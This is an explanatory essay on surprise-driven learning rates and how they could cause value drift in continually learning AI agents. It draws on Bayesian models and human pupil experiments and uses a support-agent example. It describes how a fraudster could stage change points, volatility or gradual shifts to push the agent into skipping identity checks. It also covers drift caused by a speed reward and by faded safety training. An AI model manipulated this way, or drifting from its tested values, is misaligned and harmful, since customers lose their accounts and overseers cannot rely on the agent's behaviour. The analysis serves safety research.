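# Surprise-Driven Plasticity in Continually Learning AI Agents and the Risk of Value Drift

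## What do surprise, plasticity and value drift mean?

Surprise-driven plasticity means that surprising input causes larger or longer-lasting changes in a learner. Psychologists have found it in people and animals, statisticians can show that it is a good policy in a world that sometimes changes, and engineers have begun to build it into AI systems. It becomes a safety concern in continually learning agents, which are AI agents whose later behaviour depends on what they encounter after deployment. Developers do most of their safety testing before release, so an agent that keeps learning can end up with values that nobody tested. If surprises drive most of that learning, a few unusual days may change the agent more than months of routine use.

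### A support agent and its update rule

An AI agent might, for example, answer support tickets for an online shop. Some tickets are urgent requests from people it has not verified. A woman might write that she has lost her phone, is at the airport and needs her account unlocked now. The agent can unlock the account at once or insist on an identity check. A few days later it finds out whether the request was honest (she was the account holder) or fraudulent. It learns from these outcomes how readily to trust the next such request.

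The simplest rule for learning this is an error-correcting update:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The estimate is the agent's figure for the share of urgent, unverified requests that are honest. The prediction error is the outcome (1 for honest, 0 for fraudulent) minus that estimate, and the learning rate is the fraction of the error by which the estimate moves. With invented numbers, an estimate of 0.30, a learning rate of 0.10 and an honest request give:

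0.30 + 0.10 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.37

At a learning rate of 0.50, the same ticket raises the estimate to 0.65. If the agent skips the identity check whenever its estimate is above 0.60, it will start skipping the check after six honest requests in a row at the lower rate, but after only one at the higher rate.

A learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.10 corrects a tenth of each error, so it changes more after a large error than after a small one. A surprise-driven learner also raises the rate itself, say towards 0.50, when a ticket turns out very differently from what it expected.

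### Surprise, noise and change

Surprise is how badly an observation fits what the learner expected, and there are many ways to measure it. In the purely mathematical paper *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) sorted 18 definitions into four kinds. These measure the mismatch between prediction and observation, the probability that the environment has changed, the mismatch corrected for the learner's confidence, and how far the observation moves the learner's beliefs.

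The choice of surprise measure affects how much an agent learns from an event if surprise sets its learning rate. Shannon surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what it observed. If the agent puts the probability of an honest outcome at 0.30, an honest outcome has a Shannon surprise of 1.74 bits and a fraud 0.51. Bayes factor surprise is the probability of the observation under the agent's starting belief divided by its probability under the present belief. If the agent started at 0.50, the honest outcome scores 0.50 / 0.30, or 1.67, and the fraud 0.71. The two measures rank events in the same order on tickets like these, but they differ on a ticket of random characters. Such a ticket is very improbable under the agent's present belief, so its Shannon surprise is high, but it is just as improbable under the starting belief, so its Bayes factor stays near 1.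 An agent that raised its learning rate with Shannon surprise would therefore learn a lot from meaningless tickets.

A ticket can be surprising because of noise or volatility, among other causes. Noise is random scatter in observations that doesn't reflect an underlying change. If 30% of urgent requests are honest all year, some weeks will still bring five honest ones out of ten. Volatility is how fast the 30% itself changes. Both make outcomes more surprising, so a learner can easily mistake one for the other. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, a study of human learners, points out that volatility makes successive outcomes more alike while noise makes them less alike, a difference that can't be seen in a single ticket.

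A change point is a sudden and lasting change in what generates the observations. For example, the shop starts selling travel packages, and from then on most urgent requests come from stranded travellers who really have lost their phones. An oddball is a single odd observation after which things go on as before. For example, a message in the name of the shop's chief executive, usually a sure sign of fraud, turns out to be genuine.

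An agent should learn a lot from the first ticket after a change point and very little from an oddball, but the two can look just alike when they arrive. People can adjust how much they learn when they know which situation they are in. In *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, Li, Marble and colleagues (2026) had 63 people predict colours on a screen. In one condition, the typical colour occasionally jumped and stayed at its new value. In the other, a random colour occasionally appeared and had no bearing on what followed. After very large errors, participants revised their predictions more in the condition with lasting jumps. However, the experimenters had told them which condition they were in, whereas a support agent isn't told whether a surprising ticket signals a lasting change.

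### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is readiness to change with new experience, and stability is the ability to keep what was learned. The brain theorist Stephen Grossberg, whose work on the conflict between the two dates to 1976, named it the stability–plasticity dilemma. In *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (1984), he asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos".

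A support agent with too much stability would keep turning away stranded travellers for months after the shop started selling holidays. One with too much plasticity would start unlocking accounts after hearing a single convincing story. Surprise-driven plasticity is a reasonable compromise that keeps the learning rate low by default and raises it when something seems to have changed. The worry is that it also raises the learning rate when the apparent change is misleading.

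### Where an agent keeps what it learns

An agent built on a language model can store what it learns in any of five places, and it usually does not store its trust in strangers as a single number.

| Place | What changes | How lasting | How readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model is working from, and its internal cache of that text | Usually one session | The text is readable, the cache is not |
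| Text memory | Notes in natural language that the agent writes and later reads back | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them | Readable and editable |
| Fast weights | Parameters that the model updates while it is in use | From a single input to many sessions, depending on when the design resets them | Not directly readable |
| Small added weight modules | Adapters attached to a base model that stays as it was | Across sessions, though an operator can detach them | Not directly readable |
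| All weights | The whole model, through further training | Until more training or a return to an earlier copy | Not directly readable, and mixed with everything else the model has learned |

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes memory inside the model as often less transparent than external stores and harder to edit safely. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday, which nobody can locate exactly in the weights. It is also hard to delete, so most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. Today's support agent would probably write itself a note, such as "urgent requests with a booking number are usually honest". A supervisor can find that note, ask which tickets it is based on, and delete it. If the agent had learned the same lesson in its weights, the supervisor could detect it only from the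 agent's behavior.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* classifies an agent's updates on two scales. One runs from bounded updates to those that let the agent move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and the other runs from legible to inscrutable. According to the essay, the dangers are likely to be much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. That seems right, but a readable memory helps only if someone reads it. Repeated summarising can also distort what an agent has stored, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. For example, a note that two travellers with booking numbers were honest could become, after a few rounds, a note that travellers are honest.

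### Values, and what counts as drift

An agent's values are its lasting dispositions to prefer some outcomes or actions over others, as shown by its behaviour across situations. This definition leaves open whether the agent is conscious or has goals in a human sense. *ValueFlow* (2026), a method for tracing how values spread among language-model agents, also relies on behaviour, scoring the values that agents express in their responses. But what an agent says is weaker evidence of its values than what it does with a real account, and a disposition that appears in only one kind of ticket may be just a local habit.

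Value drift is a change in an agent's values after deployment that its overseers neither intended nor reviewed.

When the agent learns that the refund form has moved to a new page, it learns a fact and its preferences stay the same. If the shop's managers decide that the agent is too hard on stranded travellers and retrain it to be more lenient, its values may well change, but the managers wanted that correction.

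Forgetting can also be value drift, depending on what is lost. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) reserve the term "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of useful information, and argue that losing information that will never matter again is not catastrophic. An agent that forgets how to issue a refund has lost a skill but kept its values. But safety training can fade in the same way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that later learning updates the same weights that encode a model's refusals, with no barrier between the two. If further training erodes an agent's disposition to protect customers' accounts, the agent has undergone both forgetting and value drift.

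Other papers use "value drift" differently. *Value Drifts* (2025) applies it to changes during post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour, usually before release. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies it to simulated personas in conversation, and compares a persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over its whole history. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9% of personas drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when the small model Gemma-4-E4B did. These figures come from simulated role-play, so they are weak evidence about an agent that learns while it works. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes something closer to that case, "alignment drift", which is a gradual departure from intended behaviour with no detectable anomaly at any single step. But value drift need not be gradual,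 since an afternoon of bad experiences could change an agent's values if surprise raises its learning rate far enough.

### When a changed belief looks like a changed value

Suppose the support agent used to insist on identity checks and now often skips them. It may care less about protecting customers, as it appears to, but there is another possible explanation.

Suppose an agent values helping an honest customer immediately at 2 points and handing an account to a thief at −3. If p is its estimate of the share of requests that are honest, skipping the check is worthwhile when 2 × p is more than 3 × (1 − p), which means when p is above 0.60. At an estimate of 0.30, the agent checks. One honest ticket at a learning rate of 0.50 raises the estimate to 0.65, and the agent stops checking. Only its belief about who is honest has changed, since it still considers a theft just as bad. The agent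 could also stop checking with the estimate still at 0.30 if the value it assigns to a theft changed from −3 to −0.8, which would lower the threshold to about 0.29. In that case, its values would have changed.

Overseers can use further evidence to distinguish a changed estimate from changed values. At the same high learning rate, one proven fraud lowers the agent's estimated probability that such a caller is honest from 0.65 to 0.325. An agent with the original values then goes back to checking, while one that has come to count theft as a minor cost still skips the check. Overseers can also tell the agent that 30% of such callers are honest and watch what it does, or test it on a case where honesty is not in doubt, such as a verified customer who wants to turn off a protection on a shared account.

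In the arithmetic, how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be are separate quantities, but nothing guarantees that a language model stores them separately. A note such as "give urgent customers the benefit of the doubt" is partly a claim about customers and partly an instruction about what matters. And the owner of a stolen account is harmed just as much whether or not the agent's values changed.

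### The two questions

Whether an agent that learns more from surprising events is easier to manipulate than one that learns at a steady rate may depend on the attack. A fraudster who knows how the support agent learns could open several accounts, send urgent requests that all prove honest, and then ask for the account he wants. This is a manufactured change, which is input staged to look like a change point so that the learner raises its learning rate. He could also create manufactured volatility by alternating runs of honest and fraudulent tickets until the agent's estimate of volatility is high and its learning rate stays up. In a gradual shift, each step is too small to register as surprising. *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon* reports that human participants had higher learning rates when a target value changed suddenly than when it changed progressively. An agent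 that learns fast only when surprised might therefore move less under a gradual shift than a steady learner does.

The other question is whether such an agent drifts more when no one is manipulating it. The shop may reward it for closing tickets quickly, which could cause drift much as paying by the billable hour can make a firm's staff less honest about their time. A steady learner could also drift under the same reward, so the question concerns only any extra drift caused by giving surprising tickets more weight.

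## Why should a learner learn faster when the world changes?

For simple worlds, statisticians can calculate exactly how to balance plasticity against stability. The best learning rate is higher when the world changes faster and lower when observations are noisier. Nearly everything that follows is mathematics or computer simulation of very simple learners, with a few animal experiments, and none of it involves a language model.

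### The best rate for a quantity that drifts

Suppose the shop audits its urgent requests every evening and tells the support agent what percentage were honest. The true percentage drifts a little from day to day, and the audit figure scatters around it because each day brings a limited number of requests. Let q be the volatility (the variance of the true percentage's daily step) and r the noise (the variance of the audit figure around the true percentage).

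The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is the optimal way to track such a quantity if the steps and the scatter both follow a bell curve and the learner knows q and r. The filter keeps an estimate and a variance w, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, write its steps as an error-correcting update. Overnight the true percentage may move, so the agent's uncertainty grows from w to M = w + q. When the audit figure arrives, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction K of the prediction error:

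K = M / (M + r)

The learning rate, K, is high when most of the uncertainty about the next figure comes from not knowing the true percentage, and low when most of it comes from noise in the audit. After the update, an uncertainty of (1 − K) × M remains.

Within some weeks, the uncertainty that the agent gains each night equals what it loses with each audit, and M settles. Setting M = (1 − K) × M + q and substituting for K gives M² − qM − qr = 0, and the positive solution is:

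M = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2

Three shops show how the rate behaves. If about 30% of requests are honest, a shop with a noise of 1 gets roughly 2,000 requests a day, and a shop with a noise of 100 gets roughly 20.

| Shop | Volatility q | Noise r | M | Learning rate K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a stable clientele | 0.01 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Large, with a changing clientele | 1 | 1 | 1.618 | 0.618 |
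| Small, with a changing clientele | 1 | 100 | 10.51 | 0.095 |

The small shop's volatility and noise are both a hundred times those of the large stable shop, so the best learning rate is the same for both. Rearranging the formulas shows that this rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise: K² / (1 − K) = q / r.

Getting the ratio wrong increases the error, whether it makes the agent learn too fast or too slowly. In the small shop, an agent with a learning rate of 0.618 would have a mean squared error of about 45 instead of 9.5. In the large shop with a changing clientele, an agent with a learning rate of 0.095 would have an error of about 4.6 instead of 0.62.

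Surprise does not affect the learning rate of a Kalman filter with known q and r. The rate starts high, because a new agent is very uncertain, and then falls with the number of audits, regardless of their results. Surprise affects the rate only if the world can change suddenly or the learner has to estimate q and r.

### When the world jumps

*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) analyses a world with change points. It gives the example of a friend who walks from her office to meet you at a café every day. Her arrival time varies with traffic and work, but its average stays the same until a new bridge opens, after which she arrives earlier. In the paper's model, the world changes with probability p at each step. If it changes, its new state is drawn at random, and otherwise its state stays the same.

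The ideal learner in this world mixes two beliefs:

new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with the new observation) + γ × (initial belief updated with the new observation)

The weight γ depends on the Bayes factor surprise S (the observation's probability under the initial belief over that under the present one):

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p)

In this model γ is the probability that a change has just happened, given the new observation. If p is 0.01, a ticket of random characters, whose S is near 1, leaves γ at about 0.01. An S of 100 gives a γ of 0.50, and an S of 1,000 gives 0.91. γ also depends on how likely the learner thought a change was beforehand. If p is 0.10 instead of 0.01, an S of 100 gives a γ of 0.92.

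Liakoni and colleagues used simulated tasks to compare surprise-based learners with a "leaky integrator", which forgets the past at a fixed rate regardless of surprise. No single forgetting rate kept the integrator's errors small both right after a change and long after one. This is the basic argument for surprise-driven plasticity, but the advantage depends on having roughly the right value of p. When the researchers tuned the learners for a very noisy world with changes on 4% of steps and then ran them in worlds with fewer changes, the leaky integrator beat most of the surprise-based learners.

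*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) proposes a rule that does not use p. It measures surprise as the distance between the learner's present belief and the belief that a learner with no prior beliefs would form from the new observation alone. This surprise is larger for a confident learner than for an unsure one, even if both assigned the observation the same probability. In simulations by Liakoni and colleagues, the rule recovered quickly after a change but made larger errors later, because it keeps the learner from becoming very sure of anything.

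### What the learner falls back on

When γ is high, the learner's new belief depends mostly on its initial belief and the newest observation, and everything it learned in between loses most of its weight. The initial belief therefore matters a great deal.

Suppose the support agent's present belief about messages in the name of the shop's chief executive is as firm as if it had seen 199 fraudulent messages and 1 genuine one, so it gives a genuine message a probability of 0.005. Suppose also that its initial belief gave a probability of 0.50, as if it had seen one of each, and that p is 0.01. When a genuine message arrives, S is 0.50 / 0.005, or 100, and γ is about 0.50. Updating the present belief puts the share of genuine messages at 0.01, and updating the initial belief puts it at 0.67. The mixture is 0.34, so one message has raised the estimate from 0.5% to about 34%.

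If the agent has a more cautious initial belief, as if it had seen one genuine message and 19 fraudulent ones, S is only 10 and γ is 0.09. The reset belief is 0.10, and the mixture is about 0.02. The initial belief affects both how surprising the message is and what the agent believes if it decides that the world has changed.

A reset also makes the learner more sensitive to new evidence for a while. After starting from a neutral prior and seeing one genuine message, the learner shifts its belief by a quarter of the next prediction error, compared with about half a percent without the reset.

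Moens and Zénon (2019), in *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection*, simulated a learner with this kind of fallback. It mixes what it has learned with a fixed "naive" belief, in proportions that depend on how stable the world has seemed. They argue that the fixed belief lets the learner forget on purpose and return to stable learning even after very surprising events. In most such models, the fallback contains almost no information, which is sensible if the learner knows nothing about what follows a change. For a deployed agent, the fallback could instead be the dispositions that its developers tested. A surprising change would then move the agent back towards a known state, although it would still lose whatever it had correctly learned since release.

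### Learning how volatile the world is

So far the learner has known how often or how fast its world changes, but a support agent would have to work that out from its tickets. In 2007 the neuroscientist Timothy Behrens and colleagues published a model that estimates this volatility from the same outcomes it is learning about, and used it to explain why people learn faster when odds keep changing. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative that needs much less computation.

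The Hierarchical Gaussian Filter tracks drifting quantities arranged in levels. The bottom level is what the learner wants to know, such as the true percentage of honest requests. The level above it sets the volatility, meaning how large the daily steps of that percentage are, and a further level can set how quickly the volatility changes. The top level has a fixed step size. When the upper levels are held constant, the bottom level works just like the Kalman filter. *TAPAS*, which describes a software package for computational psychiatry, notes that the Kalman filter is a special case of the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter.

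Two kinds of prediction error drive the learning. An ordinary prediction error moves the estimate of the percentage. A volatility prediction error moves the estimate of how fast the percentage changes, and it serves as the measure of surprise here:

volatility prediction error = (remaining uncertainty + squared move of the estimate) / M − 1

In the small shop, M is 10.51 and the remaining uncertainty is 9.51. When an audit figure is about 10.5 points from the prediction, which is a typical miss, the volatility prediction error is zero. When the prediction is perfect, the error is slightly negative, so the agent lowers its estimate of volatility. When the miss is 40 points, the agent moves its estimate of the percentage by 3.8 points. The volatility prediction error is then 1.28, so the agent concludes that its world changes faster than it thought and raises its learning rate.

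That higher rate also applies to the following audits, until smaller misses bring it down. So a surprising event can change how much the agent learns from later, unrelated events.

The basic version of the filter treats the noise in the observations as constant. Moens and Zénon gave it 200 simulated observations with a variance of 0.1, followed by 200 with a variance of 1. The filter attributed the extra scatter to volatility, although the underlying average was not moving any faster. Moens and Zénon were promoting a rival model, which handled the same data better, but this error follows directly from the assumption of constant noise.

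### Telling volatility from noise

The audit example shows how much this mistake can matter. In the small shop, with a volatility of 1 and a noise of 100, the change in the audit figure from one day to the next has a variance of q + 2r, or 201. An agent that was sure the noise was only 1 would attribute the rest of that variance to volatility, which it would estimate at 199. The formula would then give it a learning rate of 0.995 instead of 0.095, so it would trust each new audit almost completely. Its mean squared error would be about 99 instead of 9.5.

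The order of the figures can reveal the mistake. A figure that is high because of noise usually falls back the next day, while one that is high because of a real change usually stays up. The correlation between one day's change and the next is −r / (q + 2r), which is −0.50 in the small shop and would be −0.005 if the agent's explanation were right.

Piray and Daw built a learner that estimates volatility and noise together. It keeps about a hundred pairs of guessed values for the two, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to pairs that predict the outcomes well. The more of the scatter in outcomes the learner attributes to noise, the less it attributes to volatility, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

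The researchers then disabled one half of the learner at a time. They expected the remaining half to take over the unexplained scatter, and it did. The damaged learners' rates moved in the wrong direction:

| What really rises | Learner that infers both | Learner that can't infer noise | Learner that can't infer volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Learns faster | Learns faster | Learns more slowly |
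| Noise | Learns more slowly | Learns faster | Learns more slowly |

The learner that can't infer noise is the most worrying model for a support agent, because any kind of erratic input makes it easier to change. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) and *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026) both report that some people seem to learn in a similar way.

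Piray and Daw also used the intact model to reconcile two old findings about animals. In one experiment, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Those that then had a few trials without the shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. But animals that get a reward after a cue only some of the time are slower to stop responding once the rewards end. In the simulations, a few omissions after a long reliable stretch look like a change in the world, which raises the estimate of volatility and speeds up learning. Rewards that were irregular from the start look like noise, which lowers the learning rate. So an unpredictable history can make a learner more or less plastic, depending on the pattern of surprises.

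They use the same competition to reinterpret the effects of damage to the amygdala, a deep brain region important for emotional learning. In one series of experiments, rats saw a light and heard a tone, and food followed half the time. For some of the rats, the experimenters then played the tone only on trials with food. Healthy rats learned faster after this shift. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala learned more slowly than similarly damaged rats that had seen no shift.

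Amygdala damage reversed the effect of the shift, whereas it should only have removed the effect if the amygdala simply raised the learning rate after a surprise. Piray and Daw reproduced the reversal with a learner that treats volatility as small and constant, and so attributes the surprise to noise. The same simulated damage fits a result from monkeys, in which amygdala damage did more harm when a perfectly reliable rule reversed than when an unreliable one did, although the reliable rule is easier to learn. The reversal of a reliable rule is the bigger surprise, so a learner that attributes surprises to noise slows its learning more.

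This account comes from fitting one flexible model to data that other researchers had already published, and Piray and Daw accept that many of the individual results may have other explanations. The more general lesson about inference is that a learner with only one explanation for scatter will overuse it. That follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on the amygdala.

### Why an oddball should slow learning

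Even a learner that handles volatility and noise well can go wrong if its world contains oddballs, rare outliers that don't help predict later events. In *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) worked out how a learner should respond to oddballs and to rare but lasting changes, using a game in which players predict where around a circle a hidden cannon will fire. In one version, the cannon occasionally turns to a new direction and stays there. In the other, its aim drifts slowly, and an occasional ball lands at a random place unrelated to its aim.

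Let τ be the learning rate that the player's uncertainty would justify on an ordinary trial, and Ω the probability that the latest ball was the result of a rare event. If the rare events are oddballs, the learning rate should be:

τ − Ωτ

A ball that is certainly an oddball should teach the player nothing. If the rare events are change points, a ball that certainly follows one should replace the old estimate completely, so the rate should be about:

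τ + Ω(1 − τ)

In both versions of the game, the chance of a rare event was 0.14. Suppose that τ is 0.20 and that ordinary shots scatter with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A ball 10 degrees from the prediction gives an Ω of 0.02, and the player should move by about 2 degrees in either version. A ball 40 degrees away gives an Ω of 0.88. The player should then move by about 36 degrees in the version where the cannon may have turned, but by less than 1 degree in the version where the ball may have been an oddball. Any measure of surprise that depends only on the size of the miss is the same in both cases, even though the right responses are very different.

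A learner that doesn't know whether a surprising observation marks a change point or is just an oddball can only wait for more evidence. The next observations will resemble the surprising one if it marked a change point, and the earlier ones if it was an oddball.

The ideal learner of Liakoni and colleagues can use this later evidence because it keeps its old belief, along with a separate belief for every other possible date of the last change, and shifts weight among them as observations come in. Suppose the genuine message from the chief executive was an oddball and three fraudulent ones follow. If we ignore the small chance of further changes, the even-handed agent's estimate falls from 0.34 back to about 0.04. The memory this requires grows with every observation, so practical versions keep only a few of these beliefs or merge them into one. After merging, the learner can't recover in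 the same way because it no longer has the old belief intact. Even the ideal learner might act on the estimate of 0.34 before the later messages arrive.

### The assumption behind the models

In all these models, the learner's beliefs don't affect the process that produces the data. The percentage of honest requests drifts at random. In the model of Liakoni and colleagues, a change has the same probability p at every step. The oddballs in the cannon game are equally likely to land anywhere on the circle. This assumption is reasonable for traffic, weather and most laboratory tasks, where nobody gains from changing the learner's mind.

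This argument fails if someone chooses the observations to change the learner. The weight γ is the probability of a real change only if everything the learner sees is caused by either a real change or ordinary variation. A fraudster who knows roughly what the support agent expects can pick the ticket that will surprise it most, so a very high S may reflect the fraudster's skill rather than a real change.

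A learner could allow for this by adding staged tickets as a third possible cause. Suppose it gives them the same prior probability as real changes, 0.01, and can't tell the two apart by their content. At an S of 1,000, the probability of a real change is then 0.48 instead of 0.91, and it can't rise above 0.50 however large the surprise.

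## Do brains learn faster when surprised, and can they be misled?

People learn faster after surprising events, and in simple laboratory games they adjust their learning rates roughly as a mathematically ideal learner would. Surprises that carry no useful information can also affect them. An irrelevant sound can slightly change how much they learn from the next number, and one unusually bad result can make them less likely to choose an option that is still the better choice. The experiments below tested people on short games, and the accounts of brain circuits are based largely on computer simulations.

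### How people adjust their learning rates

Behrens and colleagues (2007) compared average learning rates over whole blocks of trials and found that people learn faster when the odds keep changing. Foucault and Meyniel (2024) point out in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* that these averages can't show whether people adjust to individual events, because each one comes from fitting a model to many choices at once.

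Foucault and Meyniel had 96 people play two games in which a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds and players continually updated their estimate with a slider. This let the researchers measure a learning rate for every observation.

In one game, a hidden person threw snowballs and occasionally moved, and the players had to work out the thrower's position from where the snowballs landed. Their learning rate jumped to nearly 1 at the first snowball after a move and then fell. In the other game, a hidden wheel with some mixture of blue and yellow produced one colour at a time, and occasionally a different wheel replaced it. The learning rate rose more smoothly after a change of wheel and was still above its earlier level eight colours later. In both games, the average course of the players' learning rates correlated at 0.99 with an ideal learner's.

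The two patterns differ because a single snowball gives much more information than a single colour. A snowball that lands far from the others is strong evidence that the thrower has moved, but even a mostly yellow wheel sometimes comes up blue. Learning depended mainly on surprise at the latest observation in the snowball game and on uncertainty about the mixture in the wheel game. The support agent's tickets resemble the wheel, since each is either honest or fraudulent. An agent that learned as these players did would need several odd tickets before its learning rate rose much, but it would then be easy to influence for longer.

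People can also remember how fast to learn in a particular place. In a crab-fishing game, 49 players kept returning to six spots around an island, and the crabs' positions were noisier at some spots than at others. Players came to use a higher learning rate at the least noisy spots from the first catch of a visit, before they could have learned anything about the noise from that visit. A second group of 53 players did the same. So learners can reuse a remembered learning rate when they return to a familiar setting, as well as adjust it in response to the latest event.

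People differ in how much surprise changes their learning rate. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, Nassar (2012) asked people to predict the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumped. He then estimated how often each person seemed to expect a jump. Those who behaved as if jumps were common made better predictions in the first five trials after a jump, but worse ones once the average had settled. Everyone fell between a learner with a fixed learning rate and a fully surprise-driven one.

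### An irrelevant sound

*Rational regulation of learning dynamics by pupil-linked arousal systems* (Nassar, Rumsey and colleagues, 2012) reports the human experiment that comes closest to manipulation. The experiment used the same kind of number game, and the researchers first looked for a bodily sign of the learning rate. Thirty people predicted numbers that scattered around an average with a standard deviation of 5 or 10, and they earned more for smaller errors. After each jump, the average stayed the same for at least three trials, then had a 10% chance of jumping on each trial. A camera measured the players' pupils for two seconds after each number appeared. Pupils widen with arousal as well as in dim light, so the researchers kept the screen's brightness constant.

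The pupils widened more during those two seconds when the number was evidence that the average had jumped. They were also wider overall in the trials after a jump, when players were still unsure of the new average. *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning* reports a similar pattern in a listening task, where pupils widened briefly with surprise and stayed wide when confidence was low. But pupil width doesn't reflect only how much there is to learn. In the number game, pupils also widened a lot when a player's prediction was exactly right and needed no correction.

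These were only correlations, so the researchers tried to change arousal directly. They tested 29 new people and excluded seven who blinked or looked away too often. In each trial, a sound played just before the new number appeared. Occasionally, the researchers replaced the usual sound with another from a library of 31 sound effects, about 7 decibels louder on average. They told the players that these switches had nothing to do with the task and asked them to ignore the changes.

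The switches widened the players' pupils, and they also changed how much players learned from the number that followed. The direction of the change depended on the pupil's size beforehand:

| Pupil size before the number | Effect of a switched sound on the learning rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than usual for that player | +0.113 | Yes |
| Larger than usual for that player | −0.037 | No |

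The difference between the two effects was also significant. Nassar and colleagues suggest that learning is fastest at moderate arousal, following an inverted U. A jolt would then speed learning in someone calm and slow it in someone already aroused. The number series can't explain the result, because a near-ideal learner given the same series learned no differently on trials with a switched sound.

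The effects are small. The table gives them in standard deviations of each player's own learning rates, after the researchers removed the variation explained by the size of the error. If, for example, a player's learning rates had a standard deviation of 0.30, a switched sound would raise a learning rate of 0.40 to about 0.43 at most. After an error of 20, the player would then move the prediction by 8.7 instead of 8. Averaged over calm and aroused moments, the gain is about 0.04 standard deviations.

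Even so, the experiment shows that an irrelevant event can change how much people learn from the next piece of evidence. The sound made people move their predictions further towards whichever number came up, but it did not determine what they learned. To exploit the effect, a manipulator would have to control both the distraction and the evidence that follows it. The experiment also measured only the prediction made straight after each sound, so it provides little evidence about lasting changes and none about values.

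It is also unclear how much of the effect came from surprise rather than loudness. Filipowicz, Glaze and colleagues (2020) found in *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* that, in another listening task, violated expectations explained pupil responses better than physical changes in the sounds did. Surprise is therefore a plausible cause, but a better test would use a switched sound no louder than the usual one.

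Later experiments in *Task-irrelevant stimuli reliably boost phasic pupil-linked arousal* (Hebisch, Ghassemieh and colleagues, 2024) give another reason for caution. The researchers played bursts of white noise while people made difficult visual judgements. In two experiments, with 22 and 41 people, participants judged whether a faint striped pattern was present in flickering visual noise. They were less biased towards one answer when their pupils happened to widen more. The irrelevant sounds also widened nearly everyone's pupils, but they did not reduce the bias, whatever the size of the pupil beforehand. In a third experiment, 32 people judged the average tilt of eight patterns, and the sounds did not change how much weight they gave to each one.

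These results don't directly contradict those of the number game, because the visual tasks had no jumps to detect and nothing to carry over from one trial to the next. The noise also played on up to 80% of trials, so it can hardly have been very surprising. But the results do show that a sound can widen the pupils without the effects that usually go with wide pupils. The evidence for the learning effect in the number game therefore comes from one small experiment with 22 usable participants.

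### Arousal as a sign of a new context

Li and colleagues propose that a burst of arousal signals a switch of mental context, meaning the brain's working assumption about what is producing its observations. In their theory, arousal does not simply increase learning. If it did, any startling event would make people learn more, at least when they were calm.

They give the example of a disappointing meal at a familiar restaurant. If the usual chef is off sick, the diner should taste the food without expecting the usual flavours, and should not think less of the usual chef. If a new chef has taken over permanently, the same meal should greatly change her expectations of the restaurant. She has to switch context in both cases, but how much she should learn about future meals depends on whether the new context will last.

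Li and colleagues registered five predictions from this theory before collecting their data. They tested the predictions with the colour game, which had change points in one condition and oddballs in the other. On each trial, participants saw two coloured patches for a fifth of a second, reproduced both from memory and predicted the next two. Participants completed 120 trials in each condition while the researchers recorded their pupils and the electrical activity of their brains.

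All five predictions held for the pupils and for an early brain response called the P3a, which peaked about 450 milliseconds after the colours appeared:

1. Arousal rose when a colour was likely to be a change point or an oddball.
2. When arousal was high, the colours that people reproduced from memory leaned less towards the ones they had predicted.
3. Higher arousal went with more learning in the condition with change points and with less learning in the condition with oddballs.
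4. The pupils widened a second time after an oddball, which fits a switch back to the usual context.
5. People whose arousal was closely linked to how they saw the colours also showed a closer link between arousal and learning.

The third result is the hardest to reconcile with a volume control. The same bodily response accompanied opposite changes in learning, depending on what a surprise meant in each condition. But this pattern appeared only in participants who learned differently in the two conditions. Many behaved much the same in both, even though the instructions explained the difference.

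Another weakness is that the researchers measured arousal but did not manipulate it, so they can't rule out that surprising trials simply took more effort. The second widening of the pupils also came later than they had expected, 0.2 to 1.5 seconds after people made their next prediction. They attribute the delay to the pupil's slow response, since in monkeys the pupil is widest 0.6 to 0.8 seconds after the relevant brain cells fire.

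The context theory can also explain the effect of the irrelevant sounds in the number game. All the real surprises in that game were either noise or lasting jumps, so a player whose brain switched context would give more weight to the newest number. In a game with oddballs, a switched sound should make people learn less if the context theory is right, and more if the volume-control account is right. Running the sound experiment in both kinds of game would separate the two accounts.

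If Li and colleagues are right, a manipulator who startles someone to make them learn more would also have to convince them that the event marks a lasting change.

### Overreacting when nothing has changed

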